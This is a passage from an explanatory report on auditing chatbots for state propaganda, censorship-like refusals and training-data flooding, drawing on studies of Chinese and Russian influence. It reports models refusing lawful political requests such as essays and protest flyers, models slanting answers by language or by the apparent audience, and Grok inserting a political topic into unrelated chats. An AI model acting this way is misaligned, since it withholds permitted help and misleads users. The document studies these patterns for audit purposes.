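However, CAISI also publishes findings favourable to Chinese models. It reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper to use than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, and that Kimi K2 Thinking was relatively uncensored in English. Organisations outside the US government have also found Chinese models repeating official positions. The general finding is therefore credible, but the exact percentages depend on which talking points CAISI chose and whether each one is false or misleading.

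### Different languages, different answers

Ozerov's more recent results fit the gap that CAISI found between Chinese and English. Most models tested, including American ones, gave answers more favourable to China in Simplified Chinese than in English, and the difference was much larger for Chinese models. Telling a model that it was working for a company in the United States generally made its answers less favourable to China. The models may therefore be adjusting their answers to the apparent audience.

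Models can also give another government's positions as answers. Policy Genome audited six models with seven questions about the war in Ukraine. According to CEPA, DeepSeek's answers were largely accurate in English and Ukrainian, but several of its Russian answers endorsed Kremlin talking points or added misleading details. Seven questions are too few to estimate a reliable rate, but they show that an English-only test can miss such answers.

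Reporters Without Borders tested three companies' own chatbots with just over 100 prompts on about 30 topics and got nearly identical answers in Mandarin, English, French and Japanese. These chatbots may have extra instructions or filters that work across languages, so an auditor should test the product people use, in the languages they use.

### Measuring false and contested claims

Researchers can avoid arguments about what is true by starting from claims that fact-checkers have already shown to be false. Wang, Sadeghi and Lin (2025) did this in *Chinese Chatbot Phenom is a Disinformation Machine*, testing DeepSeek's chatbot with false claims from China, Russia and Iran. The chatbot advanced the Chinese government's position in 60% of its responses. This isn't a rate of false answers, because a response can advance a government's position without repeating the false claim. It is also weak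 evidence about ordinary questions, since every prompt was about a false claim.

A more general method is to split each answer into claims and label each one. Suppose a user asks about Taiwan's political status and a chatbot answers, "Taiwan is an inalienable part of China, and Beijing has governed it since 1949. The island has about 23 million people. Most countries have diplomatic relations with Beijing and not with Taipei. The Chinese government says that Taiwan's future is an internal matter."

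| Claim | Label |
|---|---|
| Taiwan is an inalienable part of China | Contested position, stated as settled |
| Beijing has governed Taiwan since 1949 | False |
| Taiwan has about 23 million people | True |
| Most countries have diplomatic relations with Beijing and not with Taipei | True |
| The Chinese government says that Taiwan's future is an internal matter | True, with the position attributed to its source |

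Four of the five claims are factual and one of those is false, so the false-claim rate is 25%. The answer gives the official position twice, once as settled fact and once as the government's view, so the separate score for contested positions is one out of two. If the auditor combined the two into a single accuracy score, anyone who disagreed about Taiwan's status could dismiss the whole result, including the plain error about who has governed the island.

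The same rules should apply whichever side an answer supports. An answer that says only "Taiwan is an independent country" also presents a contested position as settled, and the auditor should record which side it supports. People with different political views should agree on the list of contested claims before the test. If they can't agree on a claim, the auditor can report the results with and without it.

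Questions should normally allow open-ended answers. When Ozerov forced models to answer yes or no, the results changed, sometimes substantially, and the models more often reasoned about which answer they were expected to give.

How refusals are counted can also change a political score. Ozerov's scale runs from −1 for the least pro-China answers to +1 for the most, with mixed answers at 0. Readers can count refusals as 0, count them as +1 or leave them out. Suppose a model endorses the official position on 40% of questions, criticises it on 20% and refuses to answer the other 40%. Its score is 0.2 if refusals count as 0, 0.6 if they count as +1, and 0.33 if they are left out. It's safer to report the refusal rate separately.

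Asking each question many times shows whether a false claim is stable. If a chatbot calls Liu a Japanese scientist, then a Korean actor, then a Canadian banker, it is probably guessing. If it gives almost the same false or evasive answer every time, a script or specific training is more likely. When Reporters Without Borders asked DeepSeek twice why the journalist Zhang Zhan was in prison, DeepSeek gave two nearly identical replies that described China's judiciary as independent and never mentioned her name. Repetition isn't proof, though, because models also repeat common misconceptions.

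Finally, the auditor needs to know how often the model gets equally obscure, non-political questions wrong. Suppose a Chinese model makes false claims in 30% of its answers about dissidents and 8% of its answers about equally well-known chemists, a difference of 22 percentage points. An American model has false-claim rates of 12% and 10% on the same questions, a difference of two points, perhaps because the questions about dissidents are slightly harder. Subtracting this from the first difference leaves 20 points that general weakness and harder questions don't easily explain.

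The result depends on what "equally obscure" means. Liu Xiaobo is well known in English, but censorship has made him much rarer in Chinese text. Comparing him with chemists who are equally rare in Chinese text removes the effect of that earlier censorship and shows whether the model does worse than expected from its training text. If the auditor instead chooses chemists who are as well known as Liu is in English, the result includes that effect and is closer to measuring the information lost to someone who asks about him in Chinese.

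## Narrative flooding in answers and in training text

A chatbot can give every fact on an auditor's list and still bury them under unrequested material. The Chinese government did something similar on social media years before ChatGPT existed, by having its employees post under false names.

### 448 million posts a year

Chinese internet users call the people who write these posts the "50 cent party", after a rumour that they earn half a yuan (about eight US cents) per post. Journalists and most academics assumed that these writers argued with the government's critics. There was little evidence either way, because nobody knew which posts were fake.

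In December 2014, an anonymous blogger released two years of emails from the Internet Propaganda Office of Zhanggong, a district of about 470,000 people in southern China. Government workers had emailed copies of their social media posts to the office to claim credit for them. King, Pan and Roberts (2017), in *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction*, extracted 43,757 posts from the emails. Staff at more than 200 government agencies, including the tax and sports bureaus, had written nearly all of them, and the researchers found no evidence that anyone was paid 50 cents a post.

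In a random sample of 200 posts, none argued with a critic or taunted a foreign country. King and colleagues estimate that about 80% of the whole archive was cheerleading, such as "I love China" or thanks to revolutionary martyrs. Another 14% praised officials and policies or made friendly suggestions, without disputing anything. The posts came in bursts. After riots in Shanshan, Xinjiang, the office reported hundreds of new posts about the "China Dream" and local economic development. The biggest burst, of more than 18,000 posts, honoured martyrs around the Qingming festival, when families remember their dead and officials watch for protests.

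The workers might have reported only their most presentable posts, so the researchers also looked at other posts from the same accounts, and then at posts from similar accounts in a random sample of 100 counties. Cheerleading was less common in these two sets, at 51% and 64% respectively, but argument was still rare, at 6% and 4%. To check that they had picked the right accounts in other counties, the researchers sent the owners a flattering message asking about their experience with "public opinion guidance", the official term for this work. Of the suspected government posters who replied, 59% said they had such experience, compared with 57% of the known posters from the leak and 19% of other users.

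The estimate of 448 million posts a year is much less certain than the findings about content. The archive contained 30,215 posts from a single year. The researchers had also found many more Zhanggong accounts outside the archive that seemed to exist only for this purpose, so they multiplied the number of posts by about five, which gives 0.53 posts per internet user in the district. They then scaled this up to the province and to China's 618 million internet users. However, the calculation uses about 20 million internet users for the province in one step and 14.68 million in the next. Applying Zhanggong's rate directly to the whole country would give about 328 million posts. Both totals depend on Zhanggong being a typical district.

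More than half of the estimated 448 million posts appeared on government websites. The other 212 million were spread among about 80 billion posts on commercial sites, or about one in 380. (The paper's figure of one in 178 matches a calculation using all 448 million.) Because the average share is so small, the bursts probably matter more than the annual total. King and colleagues infer that the government wants to distract people from subjects that could lead to protests, since changing the subject usually ends an argument better than a rebuttal does. They couldn't measure whether the posts distracted anyone.

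### Flooding in one answer or in many

With a chatbot, the favoured account can take up most of a single answer, as in the invented reply about Liu Xiaobo that ended with six paragraphs on other subjects. It can also appear in many answers to unrelated questions, or fill the texts that a model learns from or finds through web search.

The best-known case of flooding across answers comes from the United States. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok started bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when people on the social network X had asked about something else. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites xAI's acknowledgement that a change to Grok's response software had steered it towards a political topic. xAI called the change unauthorised, and outsiders can't confirm who made it or why. The episode shows that one change to a service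 can put the same subject into a great many conversations.

An audit that asked only about South Africa would have missed this flooding. To find flooding across answers, an auditor should ask questions unrelated to the topic and count how often it comes up anyway. The normal rate is close to zero, so even a few cases are informative. If a chatbot raises the topic in 1% of unrelated conversations, an auditor who asks 300 unrelated questions, each in a new conversation, has about a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

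### State media in training text

Waight, Margaret Roberts and colleagues studied a less direct kind of influence. A government that controls its country's newspapers also controls much of the text that models learn from, including models built abroad by companies it can't regulate. It could influence these models without anyone intending it.

The researchers collected two kinds of what they call state-coordinated media: about 530,000 newspaper articles that followed scripts from the central government, and about 199,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political ideas. They searched for the same wording in the roughly 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, a public training dataset made from web pages. They counted a document as a match if the number of five-word sequences it shared with a state article reached the level at which human readers generally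 suspected copying.

About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64%, matched. The share was much higher among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, reaching 24% for one set of keywords, but was close to the overall rate for football and the weather. Many of the matching pages were patchworks in which only one passage overlapped, but state-coordinated articles still produced 12 times as many matches as a similarly sized collection of Chinese Wikipedia pages. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who excluded all of those sites would keep most of the state's wording.

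OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their training data, so the researchers tested what those companies' models had memorised. They chose 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of state-coordinated media and gave each model the first ten words of each phrase. Five models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases nearly word for word, at least as often as they completed common phrases from other Chinese web pages. The models had therefore almost certainly seen this wording in training, although the test can't show how much of it they saw.

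To test whether such text changes a model's answers, Waight and colleagues further trained Meta's Llama 2, which suited the test partly because its original training data contained very little Chinese. They trained one version on scripted news, another on unscripted articles from state-controlled media on similar topics, and a third on ordinary Chinese web pages. They used up to 64,000 documents for each version, saving a copy of the model after every 6,400. They then gave all the copies the same training in following English instructions, asked them 144 questions about China, and had GPT-4o judge whether each answer was more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's.

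After 6,400 scripted articles, the retrained model gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time when asked in Chinese. After 64,000, the versions differed on the question "Is China an autocracy?" The original model and the one trained on web pages answered yes. The version trained on unscripted news described China's system as a hybrid, and the one trained on scripted news described China as a democratic country.

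All three kinds of text made the answers more favourable, so some of the effect comes from training on more Chinese text. The difference between scripted and unscripted news is better evidence, because both came from controlled newspapers and covered similar events. The size of the effect probably doesn't carry over to commercial models, because Llama 2 was trained on the added articles last, and later training text probably influences a model more than earlier text. Waight and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how closely the experiment resembles commercial training, though they repeated it with the newer Llama 3.1.

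The effect was strongest in Chinese. Among other languages, it spread most to Japanese and, to a lesser extent, Korean, which share some written characters with Chinese. This pattern across languages gave the researchers a way to look for the same influence in models whose training they couldn't change.

### The same question in Chinese and English

If state media influences commercial models, their answers about China should be more favourable in Chinese than in English. Waight and colleagues put the same questions to GPT-3.5 in both languages and translated the answers so that the nine judges couldn't tell which language each came from. The judges found the answer to the question asked in Chinese more favourable to China 75.3% of the time. For questions that weren't about China, the figure was 52.8%, no different from guessing, so GPT-3.5 isn't just more positive about everything in Chinese.

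When language models judged answers to a larger set of questions, they rated the Chinese answer more favourable in 68.8% of comparisons for Claude Sonnet, 72.6% for GPT-3.5, 84.0% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude Opus. Several of the models were also more favourable to Russia and North Korea in Chinese, but there was no clear pattern for Britain or the United States. The researchers got similar results with questions that people had asked ChatGPT or posted on Chinese question-and-answer sites.

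These comparisons can't separate what the state added from what it removed. Scripted articles add praise to Chinese text and censorship removes criticism, and both would make answers in Chinese more favourable. Patriotic writing by people who never saw a script could also contribute. The language gap is consistent with flooding in the training text, but the experiment with Llama is the main evidence that scripts in particular can have this effect.

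The last of the six studies in the paper tested whether the pattern extends beyond China. It covered 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of their national language's speakers. Spanish and Arabic wouldn't qualify, since no single government controls most of the text. Two OpenAI and two Anthropic models answered about 134 questions on each country's leaders and institutions, once in English and once in the national language. Countries with less press freedom, according to Reporters Without Borders, tended to get more favourable answers in their own language than in English. For the countries with the freest press, the answers were about equally favourable in both languages or slightly less favourable in the national one.

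This is a correlation, and countries with a controlled press differ from others in many ways. For example, many of their languages have relatively little text online, so a model may be worse at them. But when the researchers asked about China and the United States in the same 37 languages, the pattern didn't appear, which makes a general effect of language less likely. The results also held for most models when the researchers used Chinese or Spanish instead of English as the language of comparison.

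### Why a small gap can mislead

The models in the paper are old, but the researchers have since repeated the comparison with nine newer ones, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.3. According to *Model Audit*, a page on their project's website, every model's answers about Chinese leaders and institutions were still more favourable in Chinese than in English.

DeepSeek V4 Pro scored only 0.59 on questions about China, compared with 0.84 for GPT-4o in the original study. A score of 0.5 would mean no difference between the languages. DeepSeek's score was low because its English answers were already so favourable to the Chinese government that its Chinese answers had little room to go further, not because the model was more balanced. Even in English, it called China a "whole-process people's democracy" and vouched for the basic fairness of Chinese law.

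The gap in favourability between a model's English and Chinese answers measures how much the language matters, but not how slanted the answers are overall. Suppose we scored favourability from 0 to 100. A model that scores 40 in English and 60 in Chinese has a gap of 20 points. One that scores 90 in English and 92 in Chinese has a gap of only 2 points, but is much more favourable in both languages.

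To find that out, the researchers compared different models' answers in the same language. *Cross-Model Audit*, another page on the site, uses a Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that turns many head-to-head comparisons into a single ranking, much as chess ratings do. DeepSeek V4 Pro ranked as the most favourable to China in both languages, with about 40 times the average model's odds of giving the more favourable answer. The original paper similarly found that the older DeepSeek-R1 gave answers more favourable to China than GPT-4o's on 99% of the questions.

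Refusals can distort the language gap too. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 22.5% of the questions in at least one language, and Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 23.8%. A judge choosing the more favourable of two answers will usually pick a real answer over a refusal, so a model that refused only in Chinese would look less favourable to China in Chinese. The researchers left these questions out of the new comparison, although the remaining questions may be less sensitive than the full set.

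### Kremlin narratives and the questions auditors ask

The Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites that published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, is a more deliberate example of upstream flooding. Techdirt's *Automated ‘Pravda’ Propaganda Network Retooled To Embed Pro-Russian Narratives* quotes the American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, which thinks the sites are too badly made to be meant for human readers and are most likely aimed at the software that collects pages for search engines and AI training. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) describes an audit that found the network's articles in Common Crawl, the web archive from which CulturaX and many other training datasets derive. The audit also found signs that models had absorbed some of the articles.

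Finding the articles in an archive doesn't show that they change answers. In early 2025, the company NewsGuard tested whether they do by asking ten chatbots about 15 false claims the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the claims in 33.55% of responses, debunked them in 48.22% and gave no real answer in the rest, according to Gizmodo.

In *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, Greene and Shapiro (2026) report a much lower rate from a much larger audit. They put 6,000 questions to five leading models and collected almost 90,000 responses, about three per question from each model. Fewer than 10% of the answers agreed with Kremlin narratives, even when the questions came from Russian propaganda, and the rate was lower still for ordinary questions about Ukraine. When the models did present the Kremlin's perspective, they challenged it more than half the time.

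Greene and Shapiro attribute the difference mainly to the earlier audits' small scale. But a small sample makes a result less precise, not necessarily higher. Ridl, a journal on Russian affairs, describes another small audit, by researchers from Manchester and Bern, in which only 5% of answers repeated false claims and 8% cited the network's sites. The choice of questions seems a better explanation. A chatbot asked about an obscure false claim may have few reliable pages to draw on, because serious journalists never wrote about it. The subject matters too. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research organisation, tested four chatbots and found twice as many citations of Russian state-attributed sources in answers about peace talks as in answers about Ukrainian refugees.

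Greene and Shapiro addressed this problem by using software to write questions from two sources, documented propaganda and ordinary news reports. Their preprint, *Systematic Evaluation of Nation-State Propaganda in LLM Outputs* (2026), also separates three outcomes that earlier audits often combined: agreeing with a Kremlin narrative, presenting the Kremlin's view without correcting it, and citing a known propaganda outlet. The models ranked differently on each outcome. Gemini didn't cite Kremlin sites, Claude almost always corrected the Kremlin's view, and ChatGPT rarely agreed with Kremlin narratives.

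Citation counts are especially easy to misread. *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank, found that 57% of responses to about 180 questions about international conflicts cited state-aligned media. But an answer can cite a Russian news agency to report what the Russian government said, or to explain that a claim is false.

Some of the drop since early 2025 could also be real improvement. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) describes a later test by NPR and NewsGuard using false claims from China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots mostly debunked the claims, but the AI summaries above search results did worse. So a finding about chatbots may not apply to other products that use similar models.

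Greene and Shapiro's results are compatible with those of Waight and colleagues because the two teams measured different things. A model that never repeats a documented propaganda claim could still describe a government more warmly in one language than in another. The conditions also differ. Waight and colleagues expect an institution to have the most influence when it produces a lot of consistently worded text in a language that has little other text and is used mostly in one country. The Pravda network publishes a lot of text, but anything it publishes about Ukraine in English competes with years of independent reporting.

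A low rate of repeated claims doesn't rule out a subtler slant either. *Propaganda Signals in LLMs* (2026) examined answers about the same war for features such as framing, emotional language and the choice of place names. It found that each model had stable leanings that the usual tests of factual accuracy didn't detect.

### Measuring narrative share

To measure flooding within an answer, an auditor can calculate the narrative share, which is the proportion of sentences that give an account the user didn't request. The auditor then compares it with the share in the answer to a matched question about another country.

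Suppose someone asks a chatbot why people protested in Hong Kong in 2019 and, in a separate conversation, why people protested in Chile that year. The first answer covers the planned extradition law, fear of being tried in mainland China, anger at the police and the demand for free elections, then turns to the city's prosperity and Beijing's support for it. The second covers metro fares, pensions, the cost of living and inequality, and ends with a sentence praising the Chilean government's economic record. The counts below are invented.

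| Type of sentence | Hong Kong | Chile |
|---|---|---|
| Answers the question | 4 | 7 |
| Gives background that helps to explain the answer | 1 | 2 |
| Praises the authorities without being asked | 7 | 1 |
| Total | 12 | 10 |
| Narrative share | 7/12 (58%) | 1/10 (10%) |

The gap is 48 percentage points. If the auditor's fact list has four reasons for each protest, fact coverage could be 100% for both answers, and a test for omissions would not detect the gap. As with fact coverage, a real audit needs many pairs and several models.

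King and colleagues' work on social media posts is a useful guide to the coding. They defined their categories in advance, and two people who sorted the same 200 posts agreed 93% of the time. The categories separate cheerleading from factual reporting and from argument, and they would need little change for sentences in a chatbot's answer.

King and colleagues also point out that a method can label individual texts accurately and still get the overall share wrong. Suppose that 10% of the sentences in a set of answers are unrequested praise, and a model judge labels 95% of both kinds of sentence correctly. For every 100 sentences, the judge will find 9.5 of the 10 that are praise but also mislabel 4.5 of the other 90, so it will report a share of 14%. They avoided this error by using software that estimates the proportions directly. An auditor could instead label a random sample by hand and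 use it to correct the judge's total.

Counting words as well helps because sentences differ in length. The order of the answer may matter too, since a reader who stops after the first paragraph will miss any later facts. An auditor could record how many words come before the first fact from the list.

### Flooding or useful context

Sentences related to the question are the hardest to classify. For example, the Chinese government blamed the Hong Kong protests partly on foreign interference. Someone who asks why people protested may well want to know this, so a sentence that attributes the claim to the government counts as part of the answer or the background. Five more sentences rephrasing the claim would be hard to justify as either. If the answer states the claim as fact, that sentence may also be a substitution.

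One way to decide whether a sentence belongs in an answer is to delete it and check whether the answer becomes harder to understand. It's hard to see why an extradition law worried people in Hong Kong so much without knowing about the 1997 handover from Britain, but the answer would lose nothing if it left out a sentence about the city's new bridges. The result depends on the question, since the bridges would belong in an answer about the city's transport.

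The narrative share won't always settle whether an answer is flooded, and it's better to report the share than to argue over a cut-off. A study that needs a yes-or-no label could call an answer flooded if unrequested material fills more than half of it and the answer to the matched question has a much lower share. By that rule, the invented Hong Kong answer is flooded and an answer with a share of 30% isn't. A consistent share of 30% for one country and 5% for others would still be worth reporting.

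A large amount of official text in the training data isn't necessarily a problem. In a smaller study of vaccination schedules, Waight and colleagues found signs that public health communication influences models much as state media does. A parent who asks when a child should be vaccinated against measles usually wants the official schedule, so it's good if that schedule appears many times in the training data.

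## Telling political control from caution and ignorance

Suppose a chatbot refuses to help someone organise a petition about pensions in Chengdu. State rules may forbid the help, or the company may block more than the rules require to avoid a penalty. But training may also have made the model cautious about protests everywhere, or only in places where people go to prison for them. If the chatbot answers but leaves out something important, it may lack the information or have made a mistake.

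A single response can't settle which explanation is right, but each one leads us to expect something different from the model's other responses.

| Possible cause | What we would expect elsewhere |
|---|---|
| State rules | More refusals or gaps about that state than in identical requests about other countries |
| Company nerves | The same pattern, plus refusals of harmless requests that come near a forbidden subject |
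| General safety training | Similar refusals whichever country the request concerns |
| Worry about the user's safety | Refusals about every country where the activity is dangerous |
| Thin training data | Equally poor answers on equally obscure subjects outside politics |
| Plain error | Mistakes that vary from one attempt to the next and favour nobody |

Ignorance is often the easier explanation to rule out. Pan and Xu compared sensitive questions with less sensitive ones, and repeated questioning has shown that some models can produce facts they usually withhold. Caution is harder to rule out because a cautious model and a censored one can both refuse questions they could answer. It helps to compare a model's refusals with what a state's censors object to, since ordinary caution is unlikely to follow the same pattern.

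### What Chinese censors removed

In *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression*, King, Pan and Roberts (2013) tested whether Chinese censors mainly remove criticism of the government or try to stop people from acting together. In the first half of 2011, their software downloaded posts on 85 topics from 1,382 Chinese websites before the censors could get to them, then checked repeatedly to see which had disappeared. It collected about 3.7 million posts, and the team analysed a random sample of about 127,000. Censors removed roughly 13% of posts overall.

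Online discussion tends to come in bursts, so the researchers identified the event behind each of 87 bursts. They counted an event as having collective-action potential if it involved a protest or crowd outside the internet, concerned someone who had organised such action before, or touched on nationalist feelings that had led to protests before. For each burst, they then took the percentage of posts censored during the burst and subtracted the percentage censored on the same topic at other times.

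The average difference was 27 points for events with collective-action potential, −1 for government policies and −4 for other news. Even vitriolic criticism of the government didn't make a post more likely to be removed. Some of the removed posts had nothing to do with the government. After the Fukushima nuclear accident, a false rumour that iodine in salt protects against radiation set off a rush to buy salt, and censors removed posts about it. They also removed every post on a local website in support of Chen Fei, an environmental campaigner, probably because he had organised people before, even though the central government backed him. Pornography and criticism of the censors were exceptions to the pattern and also drew heavy censorship.

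This method missed any post that a website's software had held back before publication. The same team therefore ran an experiment, reported in *Reverse-engineering Censorship in China* (King, Pan and Roberts, 2014). They opened two accounts on each of 100 Chinese social media sites and submitted 1,200 posts. Some were about events such as a protest over farmland in the village of Panxu, and others were about government policies that nobody was protesting about. Assistants wrote supportive and critical posts on each subject by hand, and the team randomly assigned them to the accounts. Writing about a collective-action event raised the probability of censorship by about 20 to 40 percentage points, while whether a post supported or criticised the government made practically no difference.

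King and colleagues think the central government tolerates criticism because it can learn from angry posts which local officials are corrupt or incompetent, and replacing those officials may prevent unrest.

The websites' software was much less selective than the human censors. It held back 40% of posts for review, and 63% of those never appeared. It seemed to choose posts by keyword, and if anything it held back supportive posts slightly more often than critical ones. Human censors then corrected many of its mistakes. Government-run sites held back more posts than private ones, apparently because a government employee who let the wrong post through could lose their job, while a private site wanted to attract users. So the same state's rules led to different amounts of caution, depending on who would take the blame. A chatbot usually has no human censor to reverse an unnecessary refusal,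 so we might expect its restrictions to be cruder.

The finding is narrower than "China allows criticism". The researchers couldn't count what people were afraid to write, and they didn't study arrests. Their definition of collective-action potential is also broad enough to include posts about an album by the artist Ai Weiwei, because he had mobilised people before, but censors may have removed those posts just because he was a famous dissident. The definition applies to events, so a post about one could fall under it without helping anyone organise anything. The posts date from 2011 and 2013, and the current rules for chatbots also forbid content that harms the nation's image, whether or not anybody might protest.

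### The same request about Hangzhou and Brussels

Liu and colleagues tested whether chatbots' refusals follow a similar pattern. They gave ten models 216 lawful, nonviolent political requests on 18 policy topics. The requests varied by whether they concerned China, a foreign democracy or an invented place, whether they asked for help organising people or only expressing an opinion, and whether they supported or opposed the government's policy.

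In one request, for example, a user asks for help organising a peaceful sit-in in Hangzhou and Tianjin against the Chinese government's data-collection programme. In the matched versions, the cities are either Brussels and Antwerp or the generic "Riverside" and "Northbrook", and almost nothing else changes. In the opinion version, the user asks for help with a personal essay about the same programme.

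When asked in English, the four main Chinese models refused 86% of the requests about China, 24% of those about foreign democracies and 29% of those about invented places. A general reluctance to discuss politics can't explain this gap, because the requests were otherwise the same. (The gap was smaller in Chinese, where the models deflected more.)

The kind of activity mattered as well. The Chinese models refused 60% of the requests to organise people and 33% of the requests to express an opinion, a difference of 27 percentage points. The difference persisted when the user supported the government:

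| Request | Supports the government | Opposes the government |
|---|---|---|
| Express an opinion | 24% refused | 42% refused |
| Organise people | 54% refused | 66% refused |

This resembles what King and colleagues found on social media, except that criticism did not affect whether censors removed a post, whereas opposing the government raised the chatbots' refusal rate by about 15 percentage points.

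The models might have been more likely to refuse any request for help with organising, political or not. To test this, Liu and colleagues included 12 apolitical requests, such as help with a charity book drive. Among these, asking for help with organising raised the refusal rate by only eight percentage points, so politics seems to matter. But the evidence is thin, because in a test that accounts for there being only four models, the difference between political and apolitical requests could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.26).

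The averages also hide large differences between the models:

| Model | Refused about China | Refused about foreign democracies | Extra refusals for organising |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 90% | 11% | −2 points |
| Kimi K2.6 | 85% | 11% | +19 points |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 71% | 13% | +42 points |
| Doubao | 99% | 61% | +49 points |

DeepSeek refused nearly every request about China, whether the user wanted to organise a strike or write an essay. Doubao refused most requests about foreign democracies too, so general caution probably explains more of its behaviour. Three of the four Chinese models therefore target collective action, to very different degrees.

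### Restrictions broader than their apparent target

The 42% refusal rate for anti-government opinions is hard to explain as an attempt to prevent protests. The figure covers all three kinds of place, so the rate for opinions critical of the Chinese government was presumably much higher.

Liu and colleagues tested whether the Chinese models can tell an opinion from an attempt to organise people by asking them to classify requests instead of carrying them out. DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen correctly labelled political criticism as non-mobilising 95% of the time, but they refused 21% of the requests they had labelled this way. The 21% figure is provisional, because the labels come from a test in Chinese and the refusals from one in English. Doubao refused to classify 61 of 72 prompts about political organising in China, but only one of the other 360 political prompts.

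This rules out a simple lack of ability for at least three models but leaves several explanations open. Developers may fear penalties. Safety training about real dangers may have carried over to requests that merely look similar. The training text may also contribute. The researchers can't distinguish between these explanations because they saw only the models' responses.

The experiment also can't fully rule out that the models refused out of concern for the user. People who organise protests in China risk prison, so a thoughtful human adviser might also hesitate to help. Even a rally in support of the government could be risky, because the censors tolerated little unofficial organising of any kind. All the foreign countries in the experiment were democracies, where a lawful protest is fairly safe, so a model that refused requests that could endanger protesters in any authoritarian country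 would also have refused more requests about China. Concern for the user explains refusals to help with organising better than refusals to write essays, particularly essays that support the government.

Many refusals also don't survive a simple rewording of the request, which makes them a poor safeguard for anyone determined to get help.

### Comparisons between developers

The experiment compares each model with itself. Comparing Chinese models with American ones gives a much less certain result. For this comparison, Liu and colleagues used 58 harmful political requests, such as help rigging an election or planning a military coup, and 58 nonpolitical harmful requests of similar severity, such as help with computer crime.

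| | Political requests refused | Non-political requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 88.8% | 100% |
| Four US models | 64.7% | 94.3% |
| Difference | 24.1 points | 5.7 points |

The Chinese models' extra caution was therefore 18.4 percentage points greater for political requests. To see whether this could be due to chance, the researchers tried all 70 ways of dividing the eight models into two groups of four. About a quarter of the divisions produced a gap at least as large (p = 0.243), so the real grouping wasn't unusual. The gap also disappears without two permissive American models, GPT-4o and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

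Even a statistically significant gap would have been hard to interpret. The Chinese models refused every non-political request, so their refusal rate there could not have been higher. A model that was more cautious about everything would produce much the same pattern. Chatbots should also refuse to help with a coup, so the Chinese models' higher refusal rate on these political requests counts in their favour.

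In the main experiment, the American models also treated China differently, refusing 23% of the requests about it and practically none of the others. Most of these refusals concerned organising against the government. Asking for help with organising instead of an opinion raised their refusal rate by about 22 points for anti-government requests and about 7 points for pro-government ones. Concern for the user's safety is a more natural explanation than Chinese law, which doesn't govern what OpenAI or Anthropic offers to users outside China. Text about Chinese censorship in the training data could have had a similar effect.

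### Flyers and limericks about ten governments

The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) reports a test covering several restrictive countries, which can show whether China is a special case. The Board is an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions on Facebook and Instagram, and Meta funds it through a trust. The Board tested ten models, including Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, but Meta had no role in the research.

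In March 2026, the researchers asked each model for a protest flyer criticising a country's authorities and for a limerick satirising them. They chose five places that actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that don't (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US). For each place, they asked about a named leader, a high office, an institution and the government as a whole, and repeated every request five times. They also asked for opinions and for material about violence, which brought the total to 13,524 responses. They made all the requests in English from Australia, where the first five places' laws don't apply.

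The models refused 34% of the requests for flyers and limericks about the restrictive countries and 14% of those about the permissive places. They refused 45% of those about China, as Calvert (2026) notes in *Chilling Political Dissent*, an article for the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank.

The differences between models were much larger. The table shows eight of the ten (the Board shortens "Claude Sonnet 4.5" to "Claude Sonnet 4").

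| Model | Refused, permissive places | Refused, restrictive countries |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

Google makes both Gemini models, but they behaved completely differently. If Google had a firm policy of applying Thai law to everyone, we would expect both models to follow it. The difference could instead be an accident of how Google trained each one.

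The requests for opinions are a useful check for general caution. For both groups of countries, the models declined to answer 41% of questions such as whether a leader had done a good job. So they were more reluctant to produce critical material about restrictive countries, but not to discuss those countries in general. The models also refused requests involving violence at almost the same rate for both groups, but this is less informative because they refused more than 90% of such requests.

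Most models also complied more often with requests for a limerick than for a flyer. This may be another sign of sensitivity to collective action, but a limerick is also a joke, and models may treat jokes differently for reasons unrelated to protest.

Taiwan doesn't fit the idea that models follow local speech laws. It protects free speech, but it had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten places, above one of the restrictive countries. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5% of the requests about Taiwan, compared with 7.5% for the other permissive places. The models may have learned to treat Taiwan as a delicate subject, regardless of its speech laws.

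Concern for users seems to explain some of the pattern. When models said there weren't good reasons to join a protest, 57% of their rationales mentioned risk if the authorities were restrictive, compared with 12% if they were permissive. But this explanation doesn't fit DeepSeek very well. Both DeepSeek models always advised against protesting when the target was Chinese. Across all the opinion questions, DeepSeek-R1's answers favoured the authorities 84% of the time for China and 2% of the time for Turkey, although Turkey also punishes critics. Each figure comes from only 56 answers, but the gap is very large.

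The Oversight Board counted flyers as refusals if they were neutral or full of praise, so its refusal rates include some deflections and substitutions. It also tested the models through cloud services with the hosts' extra filters switched off, so people who use the companies' own apps may get different results. Newer versions have replaced most of these models.

### Rules that don't seem to exist

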